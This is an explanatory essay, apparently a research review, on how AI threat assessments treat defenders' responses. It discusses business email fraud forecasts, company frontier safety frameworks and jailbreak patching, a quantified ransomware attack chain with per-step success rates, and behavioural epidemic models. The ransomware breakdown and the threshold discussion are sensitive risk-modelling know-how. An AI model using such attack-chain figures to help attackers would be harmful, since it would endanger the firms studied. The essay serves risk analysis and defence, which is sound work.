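# Modelling endogenous human countermeasures in AI threat assessments

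## What does it mean to hold defenders fixed in a threat model?

An AI threat assessment estimates the harm that a new AI capability could do, such as how much money criminals might steal with machine-written email or how many computer networks an automated attacker might break into. The people under threat usually respond by changing their habits, installing filters, rewriting professional rules and passing laws. Responses that the threat itself provokes are called endogenous countermeasures. Modelling them means working out, as part of the assessment, what people will do, how soon and at what cost. An assessment tends to overstate the harm if it leaves these responses out, and understates it if it counts on a response that comes after the damage or not at all.

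### A forecast of email fraud

In business email compromise, criminals pose by email as an executive or a supplier and talk a firm into sending them money. The FBI counted 21,832 cases in 2022, with losses of about $2.7 billion. Working from those figures, Deloitte estimated in a May 2024 article on deepfakes and bank fraud that email fraud using generative AI could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027 in an "aggressive" adoption scenario, a little over four times the 2022 losses.

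The losses from such a fraud are a product of four terms:

*L = N × s × v × (1 − r)*

Here *N* is the number of fraudulent emails, *s* the share that end in a payment, *v* the average payment and *r* the share of the money that victims get back. Deloitte argues mostly that *N* will rise, because the new tools let criminals target many victims at once with the same effort or less. It gave each of the 26 fraud types in the FBI's statistics a risk score, and then a growth rate that depends on how widely fraudsters adopt generative AI. The published method has no separate term for what banks and their customers do in the meantime, which is close to multiplying a future *N* by the current *s*.

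Defenders can most obviously change the success rate *s*. If a firm's clerks ring the supplier on a known number before they change any bank details, a better-written email gains the criminal very little. If *N* rose as much as the forecast implies but *s* fell by about three quarters, losses in 2027 would be the same as in 2022. Defenders can also change *v* with payment limits and *r* with quick recalls. The same Deloitte article describes a language model that JPMorgan uses to spot email compromise, and it urges banks to train staff and to warn customers through their apps. But these measures appear as advice to banks, and the forecast gives no figure for their effect.

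Losses from business email compromise have barely changed so far. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts them at $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Steady growth towards Deloitte's figure would have taken them past $6 billion by 2025. The average loss per complaint was about $123,000, almost the same as in 2022.

The record doesn't justify crediting the defenders. Reported losses from all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, already close to the $22 billion that Deloitte's conservative scenario gave for total fraud in 2027, according to the trade site Biometric Update. Losses from investment scams nearly doubled, so criminals may have moved to more profitable kinds of crime. The FBI linked only $30 million of the 2025 email losses to AI, though victims can report AI use only when they notice it.

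### The vocabulary

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and against which defences. Definitions in the AI literature tend to omit the defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines a threat model as a mapping of the causal pathway by which an AI system might lead to negative impacts. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Both definitions allow the modeller to list defences but don't require it, which makes it easy to assume, without noticing, that defences will stay as they are today.

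The fixed-defender assumption is that defences and habits stay the same while the threat grows. It need not be a mistake. Bales makes it openly, writing that the paper won't discuss the possibility that AI helps cyber defence more than cyber offence, because its subject is how things could go badly wrong. Bales adds in a footnote that a full evaluation would have to check whether AI's benefits prevent the harms. This is a conditional threat model, which describes what would follow if certain claims about the future were true. Its result becomes misleading when someone quotes it without the condition.

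A modeller can let defenders change their behaviour in two ways. An exogenous countermeasure is set outside the model. For example, the modeller might assume that half of all banks will check payee names by 2028, whatever happens to fraud. An endogenous countermeasure responds to events in the model, so more banks start checking as losses rise, and no more banks start if losses fall again. In the notation above, *s* depends only on the date in the exogenous version, while in the endogenous version *s* at time *t* depends on the losses that people had seen by some earlier time, *t − τ*.

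A later Deloitte forecast, on scams in which victims authorize the payment themselves, projects that US losses will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces "societal and institutional defenses". Including defences in the definition of a scenario is an improvement, but the modeller still decides in advance whether they keep up, so the countermeasure is exogenous.

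The delay *τ* is part of the response lag, which runs from the first sign of a threat until countermeasures protect most of those exposed. What ends the lag is coverage. A good filter that few firms have installed has not ended it. (The policy researcher Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability, is one measure of how long defenders have.)

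Attackers also adjust to new defences, which is called counter-adaptation. The FBI received 10,516 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get back money the victim has already lost. Victims had learned to seek help, so criminals started posing as the organisations that offer it, including law firms and the FBI's own complaint centre.

Adaptation cost is the money, time, trust or activities given up in responding to a threat, and residual harm is the harm that continues once countermeasures are in place. An assessment should count both. A company that stops accepting payment instructions by email may eliminate its fraud losses but slow down every honest invoice. Measuring only residual harm would make this look like a complete success because it would leave out the delays.

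### Who acts, and at what point

Who is supposed to carry out a countermeasure matters, because different actors have different reasons to act. Individuals can act at once, but each has to learn separately. In January 2024 an employee of a firm in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call on which her chief financial officer and several colleagues were deepfakes. Calling the real officer back would have taken a few minutes, but she did not think to do it.

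Firms that run payment and phone systems can protect even people who have learned nothing about the threat. Banks in Britain and Australia compare the name a payer types with the name on the receiving account before sending the money. An Australian pilot register lets phone companies block text messages that falsely carry a business's name. Professions work through norms. Once accountants regard calling back to verify a request as part of competent work, a clerk who insists on doing so is no longer being difficult.

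Legislators can change who bears the losses from scams. US banks have no general legal duty to reimburse customers whom a scammer has talked into paying, which weakens their reason to spend money on stopping such payments. A law requiring reimbursement would strengthen that reason, so one countermeasure would lead to others. A model that treats "society" as a single defender responding at a single speed leaves out these effects of one defender on another.

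Bernardi and colleagues instead sort responses by which link in a causal chain they act on. The chain has five links: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. They set aside attempts to change the first two links and call responses that act on the last three "adaptation". They therefore hold the capability and its spread constant and let society vary, which reverses the fixed-defender assumption.

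The running example is spear phishing, a deceptive email tailored to one recipient, aimed at an arms manufacturer's secrets. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, as when the company hides its employees' names and contact details or the state makes punishment credible. Penalties count as avoidance, even though they come after the crime, because they mainly deter people from trying. Defence lowers the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, through staff training, tools that flag suspect messages, or a rule that very few people can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm after a break-in. For instance, the company might have planted false documents on its servers, so that the buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

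For email fraud, remedy mostly means recovering the money, and the sums can be large. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds handled 3,900 incidents of email compromise and other fraud, involving $1.16 billion, and got 58% of that money frozen. In one case, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The team had gotten the same account frozen a month earlier in a case involving another victim's house purchase, so the receiving bank flagged the transfer and the city's bank could recall the wire. A forecast based only on whether the city fell for the email would have counted the full amount as a loss.

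The scheme is good for finding countermeasures that a modeller has overlooked, but it doesn't predict which ones people will adopt. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. They think some adaptation happens by default but that it usually takes deliberate effort. For example, pedestrian deaths fell partly because people took more care and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. They distinguish reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. A forecast can itself prompt proactive adaptation, which complicates forecasting.

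### Predictions, warnings and sleepwalk bias

Deloitte's $11.5 billion figure could be a prediction of what will happen, all things considered, including people's responses, or a warning of what will happen if nobody acts. If people do act, the figure can be wrong as a prediction and still be sound as a warning.

Stefan Schubert thinks people constantly confuse the two and are too pessimistic as a result. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean the tendency to underestimate how far people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug.

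Schubert proposes two reasons why forecasts leave out the human response. The first is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than reasoning about how people will act to stop it. The second is that people mix up predictions and warnings. Some of this is confusion, but those who most want to prevent a catastrophe also have a motive to leave the response out of their forecast. Everyone knows that people will take some action, so "disaster follows if we do nothing" moves fewer people than a flat prediction of disaster.

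A reader replied with opposing examples. Europe's diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still didn't fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders assumed that the monetary authorities had the business cycle under control. Schubert answered that it was unclear whether these were meant as cases of people sleepwalking or of observers wrongly expecting them to act, and that only the second kind would show an opposite bias. His claim was only that people on average expect more sleepwalking than there is. Another reader quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters. Schubert replied that the bias is a *pro tanto* consideration, meaning that it counts towards less pessimism but stronger considerations may outweigh it.

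The evidence seems to support no more than that, since both sides were picking examples. A third commenter pointed out that settling the matter would take a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble and which nobody in the thread had. Schubert later guessed that people expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, while the real amount varies a great deal, depending for instance on how fast the disaster arrives. This idea is more useful to a modeller because, if he is right, a uniform discount for human ingenuity would be as wrong as no discount.

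### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A prediction is self-defeating when making it public helps prevent the event it predicts. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction weakly self-frustrating if spreading it lowers the probability of the predicted event, and strongly self-frustrating if spreading it is enough to make it false when it would otherwise have been true.

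Predictions that change how people act are hard to learn from. Suppose a warning prompts repairs that would prevent failure whether the original danger was large or small. The absence of failure is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome is not evidence for either. This is why an uneventful 1 January 2000 can't by itself show that the Y2K bug was harmless. When the reaction doesn't cancel the evidence completely, it can weaken, strengthen or reverse it. In Kopec's toy elections with three voters, the predicted result is at first three times as likely if the analyst's hypothesis is true as if it is false. Announcing the prediction changes that ratio to 2, 4 or 3/4, depending on how the voters react.

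The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts of this sort generally cannot be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved in 1954 that an accurate forecast can nonetheless exist. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) restates the result, saying that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction.

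A forecast can be right even when people react to it. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 60% if forecasters announce no risk, and falls by half a percentage point for every point of risk they announce. If they announce 60%, the true chance falls to 30%, but if they announce 40%, the true chance is also 40%. An accurate forecast always exists when the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast, but may not exist when it jumps. For example, if a government acts only on forecasts of 50% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 60% to 10%, every possible forecast is wrong.

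Perdomo proves that even with jumps, forecasters can make forecasts that match events on average, provided they can randomize and learn from many repeated outcomes. But catastrophes don't provide many repeated outcomes. Matching events on average is also a poor goal. Perdomo shows that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in what happens. In the smooth example, the accurate forecast also leaves people in four times as much danger as a false forecast of 100%, which would bring the true risk down to 10%.

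The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends a simpler solution, which is to make forecasts conditional. The forecaster gives one probability for the case where nobody responds and another for a stated response. Publishing them may change which case comes about, but it doesn't change the probability within either. A climate scientist can then describe how bad unchecked emissions would be without claiming that emissions will go unchecked. The essay suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk arises because people assume different amounts of safety investment and regulation without saying so.

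For email fraud, this would mean estimating losses twice, first assuming that firms keep the payment checks they had in 2022, and then assuming that most of them adopt call-backs by a given year. A single expected loss still requires the probability that most firms adopt call-backs. That probability changes once the estimates are public and also depends on how much firms have already lost to fraud, so it has to come from a model of how they respond.

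## What do current AI threat assessments assume about defenders?

An assessor who forecasts losses twice, once with today's defences and once with a stated response, has to write the defences down. AI companies do this only in part. They define some danger thresholds by what present-day defences can withstand, but the improvements they plan for are mainly to their own safeguards. Researchers who model AI-enabled cybercrime go further and estimate how often attackers get past each obstacle, but they then give the attackers increasingly capable AI while holding the victims' defences fixed.

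### The thresholds in company frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. The nonprofit evaluator METR lists twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

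Those mitigations are mostly the developer's own. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a plan from October 2024 for dealing with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. When monitoring software or an outside tester finds a new jailbreak, engineers patch it and retrain the classifiers that screen requests. This is an endogenous countermeasure in the strict sense, because the attack triggers it. Hospitals, banks and software vendors will respond to new attacks too, but a capability threshold doesn't require anyone to estimate how.

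OpenAI treats defences differently in biology and in cyber. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). Under the framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. This threshold fixes the attackers' alternatives at what was available in 2021 and leaves out vaccines, hospital capacity and the screening of DNA orders.

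The cyber thresholds do mention defences. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Neither threshold ties "hardened" to the defences of a particular date. If utilities rebuild their software, an unchanged model that met a threshold in 2025 might no longer meet it in 2028. The thresholds can therefore move with defences, though OpenAI does not forecast this movement.

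In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and said it wanted to be open with the public and security specialists. An early announcement like this gives defenders a reason to start work before release, so crossing a threshold can change the defences that OpenAI used to define it.

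Google DeepMind included defences in its thresholds less directly. Its September 2025 framework set the biological and cyber thresholds at the point where a model's help to attackers would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Any calculation of expected harm depends on assumptions about the victims, but the definition leaves those assumptions to the assessor. Google added "tracked capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

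Anthropic has mostly measured what attackers could do. One threshold from March 2025 concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another threshold, for AI research, is whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and it doesn't involve defenders. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and began publishing Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Quantifying risk is harder than testing for a capability, because the same model can pose quite different risks to two countries.

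The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that many frameworks anticipate capabilities that could tip the balance between attackers and defenders in the attackers' favour. Tests of the model alone can show that attackers have gained, but showing that they have gained more than defenders requires assessing the defenders too.

### The dispute over persuasion

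OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it judged that the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category of risk is that the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy. This amounts to a judgement about adaptation for the whole category, which doesn't qualify if people would have time to respond and some way to repair the damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but thought OpenAI should still track it. He pointed to the company's earlier definition of Critical persuasion as content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their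 own interest. He has a point about that extreme, because few people would still be able to recognise the manipulation and organise a response.

The focus on sudden harm also misses losses that accumulate gradually. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), observes that company frameworks typically look for single large events, while cybercrime does its damage through many small ones. US victims report losing roughly $3 billion a year to email compromise, which would never show up as one catastrophe. These losses continue even though victims have had years to adapt.

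### Inside a ransomware model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to quantify AI-enabled cybercrime. Its nine models range from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each calculates expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

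Their fully documented example is ransomware. Criminal gangs of about ten people exploit a flaw in an internet-facing program to get into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand money. Without AI, the best estimates are 10 gangs, 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4% chance of technical success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million in damage a year.

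The parameters for defence are among the nine probabilities that are multiplied to get the 6.4%. Each is the probability of succeeding at a step that can fail, and two preparatory steps always succeed. Murray and colleagues derived the probabilities partly from statistics on how well firms protect themselves. The table shows the five steps for which they also estimated the effect of AI. The last column gives the most likely value for each step if attackers have AI that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

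| Step | Chance of success without AI | Evidence about defences | With benchmark-solving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | Small firms patch slowly and often misconfigure firewalls | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | About half of companies have advanced detection tools | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor authentication | 82% |
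| Spreading through the network | 65% | 34% of UK businesses keep a physically isolated backup | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 58% of backups fail during recovery | 84% |

None of these parameters changes with time. Murray and colleagues write the chance of success at each step as *P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)*, where *sᵢ₋₁* is success at the previous step and *B* is the AI's benchmark score. The formula has no term for the date or the firm's actions. The victim's security is fixed at roughly "gets the fundamentals right". Most of the statistics behind the baseline cover the two or three years before widespread criminal use of AI, so the model describes future attackers targeting firms as they were in about 2023.

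If better security cut attackers' chance of success at each of the nine steps by a tenth, their overall chance would fall from 6.4% to about 2.5%, and yearly losses would fall from $102 million to about $40 million. If AI instead raised each chance by a tenth, losses would reach about $240 million. Murray and colleagues estimate in detail how much AI raises these chances but leave out improvements in security. The effects of real defences would not multiply this simply, because attackers who fail with one technique can often try another.

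The evidence they collected contains many examples of defenders and attackers responding to each other. As firms got better at restoring files from backups, criminals turned to stealing data and threatening to publish it. As security companies got better at spotting intruders, the average time that ransomware gangs spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. Surveyed firms' average recovery cost fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. The model also used reports that victims had become more reluctant to pay ransoms, but these helped to set a fixed estimate that 30% pay, with a range of 15% to 50%, rather than a rate that changes over time.

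Murray and colleagues list their treatment of defence as a limitation and say the models could readily include it. They left it out because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If that is right, it justifies modelling a long lag before defenders respond, but not omitting the response, especially when the attackers' AI is itself some way in the future. They also warn against using their figures for decisions, because language models simulating experts supplied the AI estimates for eight of the nine scenarios and for the table above. Nine human experts who worked on the ransomware case expected far larger increases than the language models did, in places more than ten times larger.

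GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models attackers using AI to build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. John Halstead and Luca Righetti, who wrote it, complain that few other models exist to compare with theirs. The GovAI study of cybercrime costs suggests that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be good because defenders get AI too, though confirming this would take more modelling and data.

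### Marginal risk and the question of defence

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made defenders a formal part of AI risk assessment in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted assessors to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Marginal risk is the harm these models make possible beyond what existing tools already allow.

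Their framework has six steps. The assessor identifies a threat, describes the risk without open models, describes existing defences, gathers evidence of the added risk, judges how easily people can defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the added risk low at the time, in part because defenders could use the same tools. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable added risk and no easy defence. Both threats involve a cheap, widely available new tool, so the findings differed largely because they considered how well people could defend against each threat.

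Later work has kept the comparison with existing tools but mostly dropped that question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as how much releasing a model adds to the societal risk from existing models or other technologies. Murray and colleagues use the term to mean the difference between their results with and without AI. OpenAI requires that a tracked harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with older tools at the same scale or cost. An assessor could apply any of these tests without considering what defenders will do next.

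Bengio and colleagues object that if each assessor compares a new model only with the models already available, a series of acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 7% almost double it. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by comparing every new model with the same 2021 baseline. But a fixed date would be wrong for defences, which may have improved or decayed since. It seems best to compare attackers' tools with those of a fixed past year, but to use the defences that will probably exist when attackers get the model.

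Developers also have less control over open models after release, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and users can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Within about that time, people other than the developer may have to replace whatever protection a closed model's safeguards provide.

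### What is known about resilience

Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to those people. They define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Against cyberattacks, multi-factor authentication helps firms resist, dividing a network into sealed sections helps them absorb a break-in, and offline backups help them recover. Governments can then adapt by requiring firms to report incidents and rewarding better security. (Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more broadly, for nearly everything on this list.)

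The first three measures correspond to obstacles in the ransomware model, so a modeller could vary them, but evidence on how much they help is missing. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Incident response in cybersecurity is relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. Which measures work also depends on language, income and local institutions.

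Measures in one sector can fail because another sector is still disrupted. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. A model that sets each sector's recovery time independently would leave out this dependence.

Funding is another obstacle. Everyone benefits from resilience, so each firm or government has reason to leave the spending to others, and AI developers bear only part of the harm. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience, and the UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a range of causes, including AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

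### The case for holding defenders fixed

These gaps are the best reason to leave future defences out. An assessor who assumes that society will mount a response nobody has funded may make that funding less likely. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that AI could shift the balance towards defenders in the long run, but only with sustained investment and coordination. Limits on access to advanced models might give defenders time for that work, but they probably won't last. Counting the eventual advantage now would mean assuming that the investment has already happened.

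A fixed-defender estimate also gives the cost of inaction, which anyone deciding whether to fund a defence needs to know. In the ransomware example, a patching programme that halved the gangs' chance of getting in would save about $51 million a year. Funders can only judge that saving by comparing it with the $102 million that firms would lose without the programme.

Supporters can also treat the estimate as an upper bound, much as climate economists once did by assuming a "dumb farmer" who keeps planting the same crops as the weather changes. If the worst case is tolerable, nobody needs to argue about adaptation. But the bound holds only if defences don't get worse and the model includes the attacks that will matter, and assessors rarely check these conditions. Murray and colleagues say their method cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack. The bound also excludes the costs of adaptation.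 A firm that shuts down its website to keep intruders out may lose more than the intruders would have taken.

When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Forecasting how thousands of outside organisations will behave would add a much larger subjective element, and a company eager to release a model could use the forecast to explain away a bad test result. There is therefore a strong practical case for caution in a single release decision, especially an irreversible one.

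### Why it can put threats in the wrong order

Fixed-defender estimates can mislead when they are used to compare threats. Suppose one kind of attack would cost $1 billion a year against today's defences and another would cost $500 million. If firms can eliminate 80% of the first attack's losses within a year by changing a procedure, but only 10% of the second's, the remaining losses are $200 million and $450 million. Anyone allocating money by the fixed-defender ranking would prioritise the first attack, even though the second would cause larger losses after firms adapt.

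Overstating threats can also change their ranking, because there is no reason to expect every threat to be overstated by the same factor. A bank can change how it verifies callers much faster than a country can stockpile vaccines. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that finds that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. In cybersecurity, they describe AI agents that find unknown flaws early enough for vendors to patch them, though attackers can use similar agents. Separate evidence is needed to tell which side is gaining the advantage.

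Leaving out defenders' response also makes a model harder to correct when its forecasts are checked against what happened. If ransomware losses were half the predicted level, the modeller would not know whether AI had helped criminals less than expected or firms had defended themselves better. Recording the assumed defences, such as the share of firms with multi-factor authentication, would let a reviewer distinguish these explanations.

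Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of threat assessments. A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably refuse to rely on defences that don't exist yet. But a government dividing a budget between threats needs to know which ones people can adapt to, and it can't learn that from an estimate that assumes defenders won't change.

Adding a defence variable to the ransomware model's equations would be simple. Each step's probability would become *P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B, D)*, where *D* stands for the firm's defences and rises, after a delay, as losses mount. Estimating the probabilities would be harder. For this one scenario, each human expert already had to supply 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, one for each combination of ten factors and five benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Asking about three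 levels of defence would bring the total to 150 guesses each, and someone would still have to estimate how quickly firms move from one level to the next.

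## How do other fields build human response into forecasts?

Epidemiologists also have to estimate how quickly people respond to a growing threat, and during COVID-19 they could test their estimates against hundreds of thousands of forecasts. Climate economists have argued for three decades about how much farmers will adapt to heat. Analysts of terrorism have worried more about attackers who adapt to defences.

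### An epidemic among cautious people

The standard SEIR model of an epidemic divides a population into four groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, exposed people have caught it but can't yet pass it on, infectious people can pass it on, and removed people have recovered or died. The transmission rate, *β*, is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying *β* by the average number of days a person is infectious gives the reproduction number, the number of people each case infects in total. If that number is 2.5, 100 cases lead to 250 new ones, and those lead to 625.

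If *β* never changes, the epidemic stops growing only when too few susceptible people remain. With a reproduction number of 2.5, this happens when 40% of the population is still susceptible, because each case then infects 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 other person. By then, the other 60% have been infected. In a country of 10 million where 0.5% of infections are fatal, those infections would kill 30,000 people, and more would die from infections after the peak.

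A constant *β* is the epidemiologist's fixed-defender assumption. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, replaced it with a transmission rate that falls as people become afraid. They named their model SEIRb, with a "b" for behaviour:

*β = β₀ · w / (1 + αf′)^γ*

Here *β₀* is the transmission rate before anyone takes precautions, and *w* adjusts it for the weather. The perceived risk of death, *f′*, is a delayed version of the recent death rate per person. *α* is people's sensitivity to that risk, and a higher *γ* makes a given perceived risk reduce transmission more. The delay can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling, since people may adopt precautions faster than they abandon them. The formula combines private caution and government rules, so it treats society as a single defender.

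Suppose the reproduction number would be 2.5 without precautions, *w* and *γ* are both 1, and almost everyone is still susceptible. Growth stops when the denominator reaches 2.5, so *αf′* = 1.5. If each daily death per million people adds 0.5 to *αf′*, growth stops once people perceive three deaths per million per day, or 30 a day in the country of 10 million. A variant twice as infectious would keep spreading until *αf′* = 4, or eight deaths per million per day. That is nearly three times as many deaths, but people's reactions would still stop the growth long before 60% of them had been infected.

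Perceptions lag behind events, so deaths overshoot this level before people become more cautious. Deaths then fall, people relax, and another wave begins. According to Rahmandad and colleagues, this feedback is the main way to reproduce the pandemic's repeated waves without outside causes such as holidays.

Under the same formula, caution would limit email fraud less, because fraud doesn't spread from victim to victim. Suppose the share of fraudulent emails that succeed falls with perceived losses according to the formula, with *γ* = 1, and that caution has already halved it. If criminals then sent four times as many emails, losses would eventually be about 2.4 times as high, rather than four times. No value of *α* could keep losses from at least doubling, because people stay more cautious only while losses stay higher. A modeller therefore can't simply assume that fear would stop growth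 here too.

### Testing the behavioural term

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from dozens of research groups. Rahmandad and colleagues compared 490,210 of them with the deaths that followed. The forecasts came from 61 models, covered 57 locations between April 2020 and March 2021, and were made one to 20 weeks ahead.

Forecast errors grew by about 8% for each extra week ahead. Models that fitted curves to past data did better than most SEIR-type models over the first few weeks, but worse beyond four or five. Several of the better models used data on travel and government policy to estimate past transmission, then made an assumption about future transmission. Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm only one model in which policy responded to the forecast itself. That model switched restrictions on or off when projected deaths in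 a place crossed eight per million per day.

These were correlations between models that differed in many ways, so Rahmandad and colleagues built a simple model, SEIRb, to test the effect of each component separately. They ran it from 46 successive dates for 53 states and territories, using only the data available at each date, which gave 46,116 comparisons with actual deaths. SEIRb was more accurate than the median of all the forecasts, a benchmark that few individual models beat. For forecasts more than five weeks ahead, it was the second most accurate model. Without the behavioural term, it did much worse than the median and worse than most of the individual models. The term also improved accuracy more than the weather adjustment or a correction that matched the model to the latest data before each forecast.

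Rahmandad and colleagues warn that they built SEIRb after the fact and probably benefited from hindsight. Limiting each run to the data available at the time removes only part of this problem, because they already knew that the pandemic had come in waves when they chose the formula. The states' epidemics also rose and fell together, so the 46,116 comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests. The forecasts predate the Delta variant and most of the effect of mass vaccination. The test is good evidence that leaving out people's response spoils forecasts made months ahead, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

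A cruder forecast, that weekly deaths would not change, also beat many of the CDC's models. Rahmandad and colleagues explain this by the same feedback. When cases grow, people become more cautious and the reproduction number falls. When cases shrink, people relax and it rises, so it tends to return to 1, where cases are steady. Forecasts of harm from AI should probably have to beat a no-change forecast too. Such a forecast would have done well for US losses from business email compromise since 2022, though nobody has shown that defenders kept those losses steady.

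In *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023) fitted a three-parameter model to case counts from US states and 110 countries, in which people respond to the number of recent cases and to how fast it is rising. They found that none of the responses estimated for the states would have brought cases to zero, because caution fades as cases fall, so some harm would have continued. They suggest that people would have to respond to the cumulative total, which never falls. A company that requires call-backs only while fraud is in the news would have the same problem, but a call-back rule written into its accounting procedures would stay in force after losses drop.

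### Estimating a response that hasn't happened yet

The test of SEIRb used values of *α* and the delays estimated from each state's own deaths. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, examined how early in an epidemic researchers could make such estimates. They used SEIRb to generate 100 artificial epidemics with random disturbances, then tried to recover three parameters from the deaths alone: how infectious the disease was, how sensitive people were to risk, and how long people took to perceive it. Because they had chosen the true values, they could measure their errors exactly.

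Sixty days of data were enough to recover infectiousness, but the two behavioural estimates were unreliable until the data included the first wave. Before then, people have barely reacted, so the death counts contain almost no information about how they will react. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan tried reaction delays from 20 to 200 days and still needed a full wave of data, because slower reactions make the first wave longer.

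Osi and Ghaffarzadegan also fitted a plain SEIR model, with no human response, to the same epidemics. It matched the first 60 days well, and its forecasts for the following year were slightly better than those of SEIRb, the correct model, perhaps because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Its later forecasts were much worse. They showed one oversized wave where the artificial data had several, and fitting the model to more data did not fix this. The table gives the error in forecasting the next 365 days of deaths, relative to SEIRb's error after 60 days. For the last column, the researchers also used data on how often people met.

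| Data used | SEIRb | SEIR, no response | SEIRb with contact data |
|---|---|---|---|
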